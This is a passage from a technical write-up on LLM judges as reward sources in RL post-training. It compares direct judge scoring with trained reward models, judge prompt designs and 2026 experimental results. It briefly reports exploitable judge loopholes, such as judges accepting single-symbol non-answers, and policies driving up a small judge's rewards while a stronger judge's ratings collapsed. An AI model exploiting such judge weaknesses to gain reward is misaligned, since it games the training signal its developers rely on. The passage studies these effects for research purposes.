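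A bonus given equally to both responses doesn't affect their comparison, and random errors caused by the order of the responses only shrink the gaps between their scores. The reward model can learn a bonus for a confident tone because the tone is in the text, and it can learn a preference for one source to the extent that the text reveals the source. It then applies what it has learned to every new response, even if nobody uses the original presentation again.

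Direct AI scoring has no such filter. The judge sees each new response inside its template, so anything in the prompt that affects its score directly affects the reward. The judge also has to score responses unlike any in an ordinary set of training labels. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama-3-70B accepted an average of 80.6% of non-answers that contained only a single symbol or a stock opening of a reasoning text, while GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. A policy could find these loopholes during training. A reward model trained on ordinary responses wouldn't inherit them, though it may have others.

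Reward models have a different weakness, which Lee and colleagues call staleness. A reward model learns from labeled responses by the initial policy, and as training changes the policy, its new responses look less and less like those.

Lee and colleagues compared direct scoring with training a separate reward model, using PaLM 2 XS as the judge in both. People preferred the summaries of the policy trained with direct scoring 60% of the time, or 56% after correcting for length. The team suggests that direct scoring did better because a separate reward model can become stale and training it loses information.

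But the presentation changed too, because the judge compared pairs of summaries for the reward model and rated single summaries for direct scoring. When a judge is as position-biased as PaLM 2 XS, averaging over both orders of a pair produces weak preferences. Rating one summary at a time avoids this problem, so some of the 60% may come from the change in presentation, but the experiment can't show how much.

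### Policies trained with different judge prompts

Lee and colleagues also trained two policies on labels from differently worded prompts. With the basic prompt, the judge chose the better summary. The detailed prompt defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and had the judge reason before choosing. Labels from the detailed prompt agreed with human preferences slightly more often (78.0% versus 76.1%). People preferred summaries from the policy trained on those labels to the other policy's 59% of the time, or 55% after the correction for length.

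The reward models ranked in the opposite order on accuracy. The one trained on the basic prompt's labels matched human preferences 77.9% of the time, and the other 74.2%. The experiment compared just two policies, so it can't show which measure is the better guide, and Lee and colleagues say the same about their result.

In a newer and much larger experiment, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained two small policies with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. A judge checked each response against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. In the standard version, the judge saw one criterion per prompt, wrote a critique and then answered true or false. Each of the other versions changed one thing. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the trained policies on four test sets. The table gives the average score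 over these sets, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Judge's task | Qwen2.5-1.5B policy, Qwen2.5-3B judge | Qwen2.5-1.5B policy, GPT-OSS-20B judge | Qwen3-1.7B policy, Qwen2.5-3B judge | Qwen3-1.7B policy, GPT-OSS-20B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 27.0 | 28.9 | 41.2 | 41.5 |
| Score from 0 to 10 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 40.7 | 42.6 |
| Verdict before the critique | 29.7 | 28.6 | 42.1 | 42.0 |
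| Verdict without a critique | 28.6 | 28.5 | 41.2 | 41.5 |
| All criteria in one prompt | 25.5 | 28.1 | 40.3 | 41.6 |

The judge's prompt mattered most for the weaker policy with the weaker judge, where the best and worst versions differed by 4.2 points. For the stronger policy and judge, the difference was only 1.1 points. Many differences on single test sets were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

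More accurate labels didn't always produce better policies. With GPT-OSS-20B, scores from 0 to 10 agreed less with a panel of stronger models than true-or-false verdicts did, but they led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues note that the finer scale produces fewer ties. GRPO learns only from score differences within a group of responses, so a slightly less accurate score that separates two responses can be more useful than a tie.

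By contrast, putting all the criteria in one prompt made the small judge more lenient, especially about criteria in the early and middle parts of the list. On science questions, the share of groups in which all eight responses earned the same reward rose from 4.7% to 25.3% for one policy and from 2.6% to 33.8% for the other. Those groups contribute nothing to GRPO's comparison of responses. The weaker policy's score fell from 37.1 to 33.2 on one science test but hardly changed on the other (30.2 and 30.6).

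Asking for the verdict before the critique also made judges more lenient toward both deserving and undeserving responses, yet the policies often improved. This is consistent with the derivation that general leniency cancels within a group, but doesn't confirm it, because the judges' overall accuracy also rose in several set-ups.

In all these versions, the response appeared as the last assistant message of a conversation pasted into the judge's prompt. Zhang and colleagues changed what they asked the judge to do and how it had to answer. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) changed the judge itself. When policies were trained with a small judge that didn't reason first, its rewards kept rising while a stronger judge's ratings of the policies collapsed. The stronger judge's ratings declined less severely when the small judge reasoned first.

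As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to isolate the effect of presentation by labelling the same responses when shown as chat turns, standalone texts and quoted claims, then training a policy on each set of labels. The compute required is probably one reason. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) compares three judges and describes training a separate policy with each as the strongest test. Because that would take several full training runs, the study instead had each judge pick the best of eight responses in a tournament.

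Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, used another substitute for training. They varied what a judge saw and had a language model revise its answers based on the judge's feedback. On a test of instruction following, the original answers met 84% of the constraints. After feedback from a judge that saw only the answers, the share fell to 70%, and further rounds lowered it more. It was 87% when the model was simply told to revise its answers, and 90% when it was given a list of the constraints it had actually missed.

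The judge did nearly as much damage when it saw the user's request but not the constraints, as could happen if a developer's template left out the system message. This shows that a judge's prompt can make a model's answers worse. But the judge lacked information it needed for a correct verdict, so the result is weak evidence about a judge that has all the information and sees the response under another role or name.
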